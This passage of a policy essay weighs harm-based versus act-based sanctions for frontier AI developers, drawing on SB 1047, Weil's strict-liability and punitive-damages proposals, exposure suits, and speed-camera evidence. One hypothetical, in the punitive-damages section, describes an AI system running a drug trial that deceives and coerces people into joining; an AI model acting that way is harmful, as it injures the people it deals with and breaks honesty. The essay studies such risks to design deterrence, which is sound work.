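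In the letter, Anthropic also put a rough time limit on the case for deterrence. It wrote that a prescriptive framework could make more sense once the industry had better-established practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years. Three years from the letter is August 2027. On this view, not knowing which precautions work is a reason to delay detailed rules, and that reason weakens as developers and regulators learn.

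When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, he called for "proactive guardrails" and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He objected partly that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He did not veto the bill because he preferred to wait for harm, so the veto is weak evidence of whether legislators were right to make fines depend on harm. A year later, he signed a narrower AI safety law, SB 53.

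### Paying for harm regardless of precautions

Anthropic's proposal would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe only if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards. Some supporters of liability think developers should pay even when they have done everything experts recommend. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Weil (2024) argued that liability should be strict because nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe. He wrote that developers should be asking how to do that, and not just "what boxes they have to check."

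Suppose a developer follows every accepted practice and its model still has a 4% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A new safeguard, which no standard yet requires, would cost $10 million and halve the risk. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected payment from $40 million to $20 million, so the developer buys it. Strict liability therefore rewards safety research that goes beyond current standards, provided the developer can pay for the damage.

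Negligence law also tends not to examine the decision to do an activity at all. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released such a poorly understood model.

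American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few companies train frontier models, so the first requirement is easy to meet. The second is more doubtful, and Weil accepts that courts may be reluctant to treat any kind of software as abnormally dangerous.

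The main objection is that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that a model whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable to build. But this is true only if the developer receives enough of the benefits. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm, but earn its developer only $1 billion. Strict liability would stop the release, and society would lose a net $8 billion. Weil suggests that customers would pay higher prices, which helps when the benefits go to customers but not when they go to other people, such as patients who later receive a drug that a model helped to discover.

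Weil does not claim that liability can handle every risk. For example, nobody would have the right to sue over AI interference in an election, and no company could pay for the largest disasters. For those disasters, he proposes punitive damages when a smaller harm reveals the risk. He also called SB 1047's safety rules reasonable and supported penalties for breaking them. He wants developers to pay for harm as well as for violations, so his argument gives little support to abolishing act-based sanctions.

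*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) favors going further in replacing rules with liability. It criticizes the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which sorted AI systems by risk and imposed duties on their developers before any harm occurred. The draft required training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete." A developer could check this only by comparing the data with a complete or representative set already known to be correct. The final Act softened the requirement by adding "to the best extent possible." The draft also relied on human oversight, but people cannot review every output of a large system, and the rare failures that matter most may not appear in a sample.

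Kretschmer and colleagues preferred sanctions for harmful outcomes because they thought rules about specific actions would encourage firms to "game the system." They proposed dividing liability according to who could best prevent the harm. If a parking garage uses AI to read license plates, for example, the developer would be responsible for updating the software when the country changes its plate design, and the garage operator would be responsible if someone got in with a fake plate. For a chatbot that is constantly updated by its developer, the developer and the company that offers it to the public would be jointly liable for failing to protect it from users who feed it bad data. The two companies would also have a joint duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, which would replace the Act's complex rules for high-risk systems.

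Penalizing only the harm that occurs could work well when mistakes are frequent and fixable, such as when a search tool repeats a libel. It offers much less protection when the first unlawful outcome is a disaster. Kretschmer and colleagues accepted that society might still ban some systems in advance.

They also did not test the claim that firms would game rules more than they would game liability. A company can avoid liability by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047's drafters anticipated this and told courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying.

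### How often anyone pays for AI harm

How well harm-based sanctions deter depends partly on how often harm leads to a payment. In *What Comes After Harm*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked at what followed 1,060 AI incidents and controversies. These were all the complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers maintain.

The researchers drew up a list of possible responses from 200 incidents. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each incident's summary and linked articles and record which responses had occurred. The party responsible for the harm made a public statement in 541 incidents (51%). Someone took legal action in 176 (17%). Only 114 incidents (10.75%) led to what the researchers call repercussions, such as fines, criminal charges or dismissals, and 65 (6%) led to compensation.

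If the chance that a harm leads to a fine were 10.75%, the formula *f* = *h*/*p* would require a fine of about 9.3 times the harm. Ordinary damages are meant to equal the harm, so if victims receive them in 6% of cases, a developer expects to pay about six cents for each dollar of harm it causes. These figures suggest that harm-based sanctions, as governments and courts now apply them, are too weak to deter.

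The true rate is uncertain, however. The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it probably overrepresents prominent cases, and less visible harms may lead to penalties even less often. The rate could also be higher than reported, because the study may have missed private settlements and many lawsuits had not finished. Some incidents were controversies for which no court would award damages, such as a photo filter that reinforced racist beauty standards. The incidents also involved many kinds of AI and defendants, including users, so the rate for frontier developers could be quite different.

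Errors in the language model's labels for responses add further uncertainty. In a check of 200 incidents, 20 for each type of response, the model's labels matched human labels 87% of the time. The 13% error rate is larger than the share of incidents with repercussions, so that share, 10.75%, is a rough estimate.

The study also can't show that act-based sanctions would do better, because it did not count violations that hurt nobody. But some of the repercussions it recorded were penalties for breaking a rule. Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition without proper authorization, and Spain's fined a company for using facial recognition without proper consent. Privacy regulators can impose such fines without proving that anyone was harmed, so the share of incidents penalized for the harm itself was probably lower than the share with repercussions.

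## Proposals that combine the two

Harm-based sanctions deter poorly when the harm would exceed what a developer can pay. Act-based sanctions are hard to set when the regulator does not know how risky an act is. Four kinds of proposal combine features of both to get around these problems.

### Charging for the catastrophe that could have happened

Weil would keep harm as the trigger for payment but base the amount on the risk the developer took. When an AI system caused a modest harm related to a possible catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought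 the system was safe but could not have been sure that any failure would be so limited.

Suppose a system had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, more than its developer could pay. The expected harm is $100 million. If the system instead causes $1 million of harm, the developer would pay $1 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. When there are several victims, a formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives each one's share:

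*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, here $100 million. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm expected from the system. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury cuts the risk by only 10%. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms. A patient whom the system deceived would receive more than one who lost the same amount through an ordinary arithmetic error, because precautions against deception would do more to reduce the catastrophic risk.

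The $100 million award is large enough only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If it had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for a risk worth $100 million, so the award should be $1 billion. The formula gives that figure if *C*<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected before release, but Weil suggests estimating *C*<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done, which gives $100 million. If the smaller harm were no more likely than the catastrophe, the award would have to be $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. The proposal therefore works only for dangers that are much more likely to appear first as a harm the developer can afford than as a catastrophe. Weil accepts that catastrophes without such warnings would need other policies.

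Somebody must still get hurt before anyone can sue, so Waymo would owe nothing for the Atlanta pass. Weil also concedes, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that developers might eliminate the small harms without doing much about the catastrophic risk. His formula partly prevents this. A developer that halves the small harms still owes the same total in punitive damages, because the same *N* is divided among fewer victims, but a developer that eliminates them owes nothing.

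A jury would estimate the probability of catastrophe after hearing rival experts. Weil suggests that the experts test the model and estimate, for each route to disaster, the chance that it could follow the route and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 5% and 2%, the probability would be one in 1,000. The jury would have to judge what a reasonable developer should have believed before release, without raising its estimate just because an accident followed. Weil argues that random errors by juries matter little, since developers respond to the average award they expect. But juries could easily err in the same direction, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. An estimate of one in 100 would raise the award in the example to $1 billion, and one in 10,000 would cut it to $10 million.

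The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting this discretion with a fixed formula that raises damages for each item on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and doubts it would remove much discretion, because many of the items are matters of degree.

American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed compensation. In the example, punitive damages are 100 times compensation. Weil does not expect courts to abandon the recklessness requirement on their own, though a state legislature could remove it.

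In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that such an unclear signal would make developers more careful, since they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. Trout instead proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, which it could do before any harm occurred. The fee would be based on risk estimates from a survey of experts and developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Developers would still benefit from understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee and surveying mostly independent experts. Weil's objection to taxes on AI also applies to this proposal. He thinks nobody can yet measure a system's risk accurately before release, and that a harmful failure provides better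 evidence.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an overconfident developer would have to convince a more cautious insurer. He says insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, so they would leave the largest risks to punitive damages. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February in which Weil would propose this combination, with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

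### Suing over exposure alone

Some scholars would let people sue for risk itself, which negligence law does not normally allow. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence. People exposed to a toxic substance must usually wait until they fall ill to sue, and by then the company responsible may have closed. Advocates of exposure suits, including the economist William Landes and the judge Richard Posner, would let them sue at once for their expected loss.

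Suppose faulty AI software gives 1,000 patients too much radiation, and each now has a 10% chance of a cancer that would cost $1 million. Under the usual rule, about 100 of them will eventually develop cancer and sue for $1 million each. With exposure suits, all 1,000 could sue now for $100,000 each. Either way, the claims total $100 million before legal costs.

Critics fear a race to file, in which patients rush to sue before the company runs out of money. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Do Exposure Suits Produce a "Race to File"?*, modeled each victim's choice between suing now and waiting. If filing costs $20,000, a patient who sues now nets $80,000, while one who waits has a 10% chance of netting $980,000, worth $98,000 on average. Waiting is better if the company will still be able to pay, because patients who stay healthy never pay to file.

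If the company cannot cover all the illnesses, some patients will race to file claims. In the example, patients with less than a 2% chance of cancer would not, because filing would cost more than the claim was worth. The patients at highest risk would file first, so the money would go to the most exposed people before those who became ill.

If the company can pay for all the illnesses, patients don't need to race to sue. As long as each patient expects the others to wait, waiting is best for everyone. But if enough patients expect a race, they may start one, as in a bank run. The legal costs of the extra suits could then bankrupt a company that would otherwise have survived, leaving every victim worse off.

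The model also weakens the argument that exposure suits would make companies more careful. A company that expects an accident to bankrupt it will lose everything with or without exposure suits, so the suits give it no extra reason to prevent the accident. A company that could pay for all the illnesses will take more care only if it expects a race to bankrupt it. The argument is stronger when a company might fail for unrelated reasons before the illnesses appear, as an AI startup easily could.

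Miceli and Segerson assume that the court knows each victim's chance of illness. A doctor might be able to estimate that from a radiation dose, but nobody can reliably estimate the risk from releasing a frontier model. Catastrophic risk may also be spread too thinly for individual suits. If a release gave each of 300 million people a one in a million chance of dying, and a life were worth $10 million, the claims would total $3 billion. But each claim would be worth only $10, and nobody would sue alone for that. The law professor Rosenberg, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, favors requiring victims of mass exposure to sue collectively, and considers deterrence the best justification for claims based on risk. A collective suit would solve the problem of filing costs, but the court would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, without even a small harm as evidence.

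### Safety rules backed by liability

A government can both enforce safety rules and make firms pay for the harm they cause. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why this can work better than either policy alone. A single standard is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones, while liability deters too little if firms can't pay or might not be sued. When a government uses both, the standard sets a minimum and liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it.

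In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. A regulator relying on a standard alone should require every firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms are also liable, the best standard depends on their assets and how likely victims are to sue.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit after harm | Best required spending | Firms that spend more than required |
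|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | None |

When liability works well, the regulator can relax the standard because most firms will exceed it anyway. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to add anything. AI catastrophes resemble that row, since no developer could pay for the damage. Preventing them would depend entirely on the rules, in the area where regulators know least about what to require.

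Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts repeating a mistake they could correct. For example, if victims sue only half the time, courts could double the damages. Schmitz shows that if courts did this and all firms were equally wealthy, combining the policies would never help, because rules alone would be best if the firms were poor and liability alone would be best if they were rich. But if firms differ in wealth and the same rules apply to all, using both can be better, because the rules control the poor firms while liability gives the rich ones a reason to do more.

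This gives a reason to combine the two policies for AI, where developers range from startups to Alphabet. It also suggests that small developers need safety rules most, yet SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold could still make sense because the most expensive models may be the most dangerous, whereas Schmitz assumes that a firm's wealth doesn't affect how much harm it can do.

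Uncertainty about the law is another argument for safety rules. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, consider firms that are liable only for negligence but do not know how much care a court will demand. A firm may take too little care because the court might excuse it anyway, or too much because a little extra could spare it from paying damages at all. When the uncertainty is great enough, firms take too little care. The 1987 working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with this problem, and frontier AI has it too. A minimum standard can correct this shortfall in care. Schmitz replies that in this model a standard alone could produce the ideal level of care, so the model does not explain why anyone would need liability as well.

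Courts already connect rules to liability through the doctrine of negligence per se. If someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, the violation can prove carelessness. For example, if a driverless car illegally passed a stopped school bus and hit a child, the family could rely on the traffic violation instead of arguing about what a reasonable developer would have done. They would still have to show that the violation caused the injury.

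Suppose a developer skips a test required by statute, and its model then causes $10 million of harm that the test would have prevented. If the statute raised the victims' chance of proving carelessness from 30% to 90%, it would raise the developer's expected payment from $3 million to $9 million, even if the regulator never noticed the missing test. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that liability is especially useful when violations are hard for regulators to detect.

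Obeying the rules does not usually protect a firm from liability. This fits the economic models, in which the best standard is often a low minimum that a firm may meet without having done enough. A firm that falls short of it has probably been careless.

Negligence per se works best for specific rules about unsafe acts. It is harder to apply to process duties, because a victim might struggle to show that a late report or an incomplete safety plan caused an injury. Voluntary guidelines have less force, since a court can treat a breach of them as evidence of carelessness but not as proof.

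Supporters of combining regulation and liability disagree about which should lead. Van der Merwe and his coauthors would choose regulation if they had to pick one, partly because victims may never learn that an AI system was involved in their loss. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives liability the main role. He argues that a regulator has to know both how large the risks are and what to do about them, while a court only has to know how large they are.

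### Learning from near misses

Another approach treats violations and near misses mainly as information. Developers would report them, find the cause and fix it, and would be penalized for hiding an incident or failing to correct the problem.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who has co-founded several AI and data companies, proposes something close to this in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He argues that no test before release can cover every tool and setting an AI system will encounter. He calls for an "AI Safety Management System," in which independent assessors would continuously check how systems behave in use. Developers that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would receive legal protection. Stoica also thinks conduct that is illegal for a person should stay illegal when an AI system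 does it, so he would not abolish act-based sanctions. He does not say what penalty a developer should face for hiding an incident.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from a different starting point in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study funded by Microsoft. They argue that supervising firms after the fact stops working when AI systems act in ways their users did not expect. The user may not know about a flaw the developer built in, and the developer may not know how the user will apply the system. They describe good governance as a cycle of identifying risks, adding safeguards, monitoring for failures and correcting them.

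Ordinary fines can discourage the reporting that this cycle needs. Suppose a developer discovers that its cars have broken a rule 1,000 times. The fine is $300 per violation, and the authorities would detect 10% of the violations on their own. Reporting them all would cost $300,000, while staying silent would cost $30,000 on average. Protected reporting removes the $300,000 fine, but the developer may still have to pay for a repair. If the repair costs $2 million and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a cover-up, the penalty for concealment must exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper on average. Drug safety and other industries provide evidence on how much protection increases reporting in practice.

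Protected reporting could also conflict with Weil's proposal. The punitive damages he proposes depend on what the developer knew or should have known about the risk, so reporting a near miss could later help a victim win a larger award. The developer would therefore have a reason not to report, even if reporting spared it a fine.

"Failure to correct" is also hard to define. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after its recall. A regulator that followed the learning approach would have to decide whether Waymo had tried hard enough and how many more attempts to allow. Forgiving the first violations also gives developers less reason to prevent them. A company could release a system early, let the public discover its faults and pay only for the repairs. That might be tolerable for faults that cause near misses first, but the approach doesn't protect against a fault whose first sign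 is a disaster.

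## Traffic cameras and whether punishing violations prevents injuries

A fine for breaking a rule prevents injuries only if it makes people break the rule less often and accidents then become rarer. Traffic cameras provide the best-measured test of both steps. Cameras measure how fast people drive, police record crashes on the same roads, and governments have installed and removed cameras at different times, so researchers can compare roads with and without them.

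### Why speed is a strong proxy

A faster driver has less time to react and hits harder. Road safety researchers often summarize the effect with the power model, in which the number of fatal crashes *F* varies with the fourth power of average speed *v*:

*F*<sub>after</sub> / *F*<sub>before</sub> = (*v*<sub>after</sub> / *v*<sub>before</sub>)<sup>4</sup>

If average speed falls by 5%, there are about 19% fewer fatal crashes (0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.81). On a road where cars average 50 km/h, a 5% drop is only 2.5 km/h.

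The exponent of four is a rough guide. Bauernschuster and Rekers (2022), in *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, cite an American study in which two extra miles per hour raised fatality rates by roughly 35%. For traffic averaging 60 miles per hour, the power model would predict a 14% increase. In Germany, where many stretches of autobahn have no speed limit, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum (2025) estimated that a limit of 120 km/h would cut deaths by 35% and crashes with severe injuries by 26%. The estimates differ, but all suggest that modest changes in speed have a large effect on deaths.

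A regulator with a curve like this can estimate the expected harm from a violation, which regulators can't yet do for most AI rules. If a road has one fatal crash per 100 million kilometers of driving, and each crash is valued at $10 million, fatal crashes cost an average of 10 cents per kilometer. Under the power model, a 10% higher speed raises that cost by 46%, or 4.6 cents. If cameras catch a speeding driver once every 1,000 kilometers, a $46 fine covers the extra harm. The model describes the average speed of traffic and may not hold exactly for a single car, but the regulator can use it as a starting point.

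### Fewer crashes where cameras go up

Cochrane's 2010 review, *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, covered 35 studies. Every study that measured average speed found that it fell after cameras went up. Compared with roads without cameras, average speed fell by 1% to 15% and the share of vehicles speeding by 14% to 65%. All 28 studies that counted crashes found fewer near the cameras, with most reporting a drop of 14% to 25%. Fatal and serious-injury crashes fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best and thought they differed too much to combine into a single estimate.

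Agreement among 28 studies would be stronger evidence if their errors were independent, but many share a bias from regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Officials put cameras where many crashes have happened recently. Some of those places are dangerous, while others were just unlucky and would have improved without a camera. An article in The Conversation warns that evaluations often ignore factors that make cameras look more effective than they are.

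This error can be large under Britain's rules for choosing camera sites, which normally required at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometer in three years. Suppose 1,000 one-kilometer stretches of road are equally dangerous and average two such collisions every three years. If collisions happen at random, about 143 stretches will have four or more in a given three years, with an average of 4.5. Over the next three years, those 143 will average two again, a drop of 56% even if the cameras have no effect.

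In *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, Tang (2017) tried to avoid this problem with data on 2,548 fixed cameras, more than 70% of those in Great Britain. Tang compared crashes within 500 meters of a new camera with crashes at sites that would get a camera later. Officials eventually chose both groups of sites for cameras, so the groups should be more alike than roads with cameras and roads without. In a separate check, Tang added 694 sites that had met the crash criteria but never got a camera.

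| Outcome near the camera | Compared only with sites that got cameras later | With never-chosen sites added |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | −20% | −9% |
| Slight injuries | −19% | −6% |
| Serious injuries | −31% | −28% |
| Deaths | −58% | −53% |

Tang prefers the larger estimates. Officials may have passed over some sites because they expected crashes there to fall anyway, in which case a comparison with never-chosen sites would understate the effect of cameras. But the preferred comparison uses each later site's record from the three years before its camera arrived, and a bad record in those years helped the site qualify. Bad luck at those sites therefore makes the earlier cameras look more effective than they were. The true reduction in crashes is probably between 9% and 20%. Serious injuries and deaths fell by more than crashes did, which is consistent with the power model, and the choice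 of comparison affects those estimates much less.

Tang calculates that another 1,000 cameras would save 190 lives a year, which is probably an overestimate. The calculation for deaths excludes sites where nobody died during the study, so it is based on only 426 of the 1,481 cameras in the preferred comparison. Across all the sites, roads within two kilometers of a camera had previously averaged about 0.1 deaths per kilometer a year. Reducing that rate by 58% would save about 60 lives a year per 1,000 cameras.

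The study also has an error in the other direction, because it overstates the cost of delays. It counts a delay of 1.24 minutes for every driver who passes a camera, but that is the total time it takes to drive the monitored kilometer at the reduced speed. Slowing from 58 to 48 km/h adds only about 12 seconds. With both corrections, a camera's benefits exceed its costs by about £60,000 a year, compared with Tang's figure of £21,000.

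### Braking at the camera and speeding up after it

Drivers who know where a camera is can slow down for it and then speed up again, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. Tang looked for it by measuring crashes in 100-meter steps away from each camera. Most of the benefit came within 500 meters, and there was none beyond 700 meters. Beyond 1.5 kilometers, crashes, serious injuries and deaths rose, perhaps because some drivers were making up time, but the increase was small compared with the reduction near the camera.

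Sudden braking at the camera can cause crashes too. Tang suggests this is one reason cameras prevented a smaller share of crashes than of deaths. It may also explain why cameras became more effective over time, as drivers learned where the cameras were and stopped braking at the last moment. Britain has painted its cameras bright yellow since 2002 and puts up warning signs before them, partly to prevent late braking. Drivers can then approach the cameras more safely, but they also learn where they can speed without being caught.

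Average-speed cameras reduce this problem. They record a car's number plate at two points and calculate its speed from the time it took to travel between them, so braking at one point gains the driver little.

### How drivers respond to a ticket

The town of Říčany, near Prague, installed average-speed cameras on five commuter roads in 2014. The cameras recorded every passing car, including those that obeyed the limit. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used four years of this data, covering 26 million trips by more than 1.3 million cars, to study how getting a ticket changed later driving.

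Police sent tickets only to drivers going at least 14 km/h over the limit, and they did not publish this threshold. A driver caught at 14.1 km/h over is probably much like one caught at 13.9, except that only the first gets a ticket, so comparing drivers just above and just below the threshold isolates the effect of the ticket.

After a ticket, the share of trips above the speed limit fell by about a third, from 30% to 20%. The share fast enough to get another ticket fell by 70%, and average speed fell by about 3%. Drivers slowed down in the other camera zones as well as the one where they had been caught. On an unmonitored stretch between two zones, Dušek and Traxler found no sign that ticketed drivers sped up to recover lost time, though a traffic light on the route made that measurement imprecise. Among cars that passed the cameras regularly, the effect lasted at least two years.

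The study did not measure crashes. The power model implies that slowing all traffic by 3% would reduce fatal crashes by about 11%.

The size of the fine mattered much less than getting one. The fine rose from about $40 to about $85 at 23 km/h over the limit, but the higher fine had no clear additional effect on the average driver. There were some signs of an effect when traffic was light and speeding was easy. In another study, Dušek and Traxler found that sending tickets sooner made no robust difference to speeding either.

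In the formula *f* = *h*/*p*, doubling the fine makes up for halving the detection probability. The Czech results suggest that people may not respond so precisely. People learn from a first ticket that the cameras work, and an extra $45 then has little further effect. But both fines were small, and the study measured how people respond to a fine they have just received, not to the announcement of a much larger one.

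Most drivers also didn't learn how far over the limit they could drive without getting a ticket. If they had, many would have driven just under the threshold of 14 km/h over the limit. Instead, ticketed drivers mostly slowed to just below the speed limit, so keeping the threshold secret made the tickets more effective.

In the first few weeks after a ticket, the speeding rate of cars registered to companies and other organizations fell by about two percentage points less than that of private cars, although the difference later shrank. Dušek and Traxler suggest that some organizations paid the fine without promptly telling the driver.

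### When enforcement stops

The Czech cameras stayed in place, so ticketed drivers had good reason to keep expecting tickets. German police instead ran "Blitzmarathons," which were mostly single days of intense speed checks announced in advance. On these days, the average county had about 24 temporary speed checks, up from the usual six. Local media published the locations and warned about the dangers of speeding. Bauernschuster and Rekers studied the effect on crashes in all 402 German counties between 2011 and 2014, using the fact that states took part on different days.

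Crashes fell by 7.5% on Blitzmarathon days, and the number of people with slight injuries fell by 8.5%. Cars drove an average of 1.7 km/h (2.4%) slower, which would mean 9% fewer fatal crashes under the power model. The estimated drop in deaths was 4.8%, but deaths in a single county on a single day are so rare that the study could easily have missed a much larger effect or picked up a drop that was only chance.

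The effect disappeared as soon as the day ended, except in Bavaria, where police continued the checks for another week and crashes stayed lower that week too. On autobahn stretches without a speed limit, crashes did not change on Blitzmarathon days, although drivers there had heard the same warnings. Drivers seem to have responded to the threat of fines rather than to information about danger.

This kind of enforcement takes a lot of labor. More than 13,000 officers took part in the nationwide Blitzmarathon of 2014. A 7.5% reduction across the country is about 70 crashes, so the police deployed roughly 180 officers for each crash they prevented.

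Ontario's government finished removing speed cameras from the province's municipalities in November 2025, according to Global News' *Speeding increases in Toronto significantly after province turns off cameras* (2026). The following June, a city report found that speeds had risen at 101 of the 104 Toronto locations with comparable data. The share of vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2% to 8.1%, according to The Canadian Press' *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras* (2026).

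Speeding well above the limit increased even more. In school and community safety zones, the number of drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by nearly 400% (Wilson, 2026, *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent*). On Toronto's Parkside Drive, the number of vehicles going 60 km/h or faster was up more than 500% in July (Wilson, 2026, *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%*). Many drivers in Ottawa also sped up where there had been cameras (Marano, 2026, *Concerns grow as speeds increase at former Ottawa photo radar camera spot*).

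The percentages are so large partly because few drivers had been speeding that much while the cameras were there. The Toronto figures come from a simple before-and-after comparison, but regression to the mean is unlikely to explain them. The province removed every camera at once instead of picking sites with unusually good records, and speeds rose almost everywhere. The figures are strong evidence that the cameras had been slowing drivers down. They don't measure injuries, though, and fatal crashes on any one street are so rare that an increase could take years to show.

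Ontario also illustrates a political weakness of act-based sanctions. Cameras fine many voters who have hurt nobody. By April 2025, someone had reportedly cut down the Parkside Drive camera four times in a few months. Critics often accuse governments of using cameras to raise money, though in Britain the surplus in 2006–7 was only £4 from each £60 penalty, according to Allsop (2010). A company has less reason to make expensive changes to avoid a penalty that a future government may drop.

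### When one danger replaces another

Houston's red-light cameras were much less successful. A driver approaching a light as it changes can keep going and risk hitting a car on the cross street, or brake hard and risk being hit from behind. The cameras penalize only drivers who run the red light.

Houston's voters ended the city's camera program in a referendum. *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) studied the effect using 12 years of police crash records with precise locations. Because the vote ended the whole program, officials could not choose which intersections lost their cameras based on recent crashes. Regression to the mean is therefore less of a concern than in studies of newly installed cameras.

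The cameras changed the mix of crashes, but Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras reduced the total number of crashes or injuries. In a 2017 draft, they reported weak signs that injuries fell after the cameras were removed, though injury crashes were too rare for a firm conclusion.

A fine can increase expected harm even when it equals the expected harm from the violation. Suppose a driver approaching a traffic light would cause $2 of expected harm to other people by running it and $3 by braking hard. Running the light saves the driver $1 of time, so without a camera the driver runs it. If a camera adds an expected fine of $2, the driver brakes, and expected harm rises from $2 to $3.

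The formula *f* = *h*/*p* fails here because it ignores what the driver does instead. The fine should reflect only the extra danger of the violation compared with that alternative:

*f* = (*h*<sub>violation</sub> − *h*<sub>alternative</sub>) / *p*

In this example, the difference is negative, so the driver should pay no fine. For a driver far enough back to stop gently, braking might cause only $0.10 of expected harm, so the expected fine should be $1.90. A camera that fines both drivers the same amount will deter some dangerous driving but also cause some.

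Speed cameras have less of this problem because the usual alternative to speeding is driving more slowly, which is safer in almost every kind of crash. Fining an act works best when what people do instead is clearly less dangerous. Otherwise, the regulator needs to penalize the substitute as well, or measure total crashes to check that one kind has not just replaced another.

In principle, a harm-based sanction avoids this problem, since a driver would pay for a crash whichever choice caused it. But courts usually blame a rear-end crash on the driver behind, so the one who braked would often pay nothing. Strict liability for every crash a driver's car contributed to would come closer to covering both dangers.

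In an article by the American Economic Association, Gallagher suggests that red-light cameras could work at intersections with high rates of side-impact crashes year after year, but would prefer to change the intersections themselves, for example by building roundabouts. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019.

### What carries over to a fleet that shares its software

Each human driver has to learn about enforcement separately, and in Říčany fewer than 4% of the cars that passed the cameras ever received a ticket. A company that runs driverless cars can respond to a single ticket by changing every car it operates, so a few cameras could change how a whole fleet drives, even in cities without cameras. This only works if the ticket reaches someone who can change the software. If an accounts department pays it and tells nobody, the company will respond even less than the Czech organizations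 did.

The size of the fine should also matter more to a company than it did to Czech drivers. Suppose a fleet earns two extra cents per mile by driving slightly over the limit, because its cars complete more trips. Over two million miles a week, that is $40,000. If cameras catch 100 violations a week, speeding is still profitable with a $300 fine, which costs the company $30,000, but not with a $600 fine, which costs $60,000. A company with good records can do this calculation easily, which makes its behavior closer to what the economic formula assumes.

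The same records would make secret thresholds much less useful. If police ignored anything less than 14 km/h over the limit, a company could soon work that out by comparing its tickets with its own speed logs, and set its cars to drive 13 km/h over. A regulator should expect fleets to drive as fast as its enforcement allows.

A fleet could also time its slowdowns more precisely than people can, so that its vehicles slow only while they are within a camera's range. Fixed cameras that work fairly well on human drivers could then do almost nothing for safety on the rest of the road. Speed logs from entire trips would show speeding between cameras, provided the regulator could trust them.

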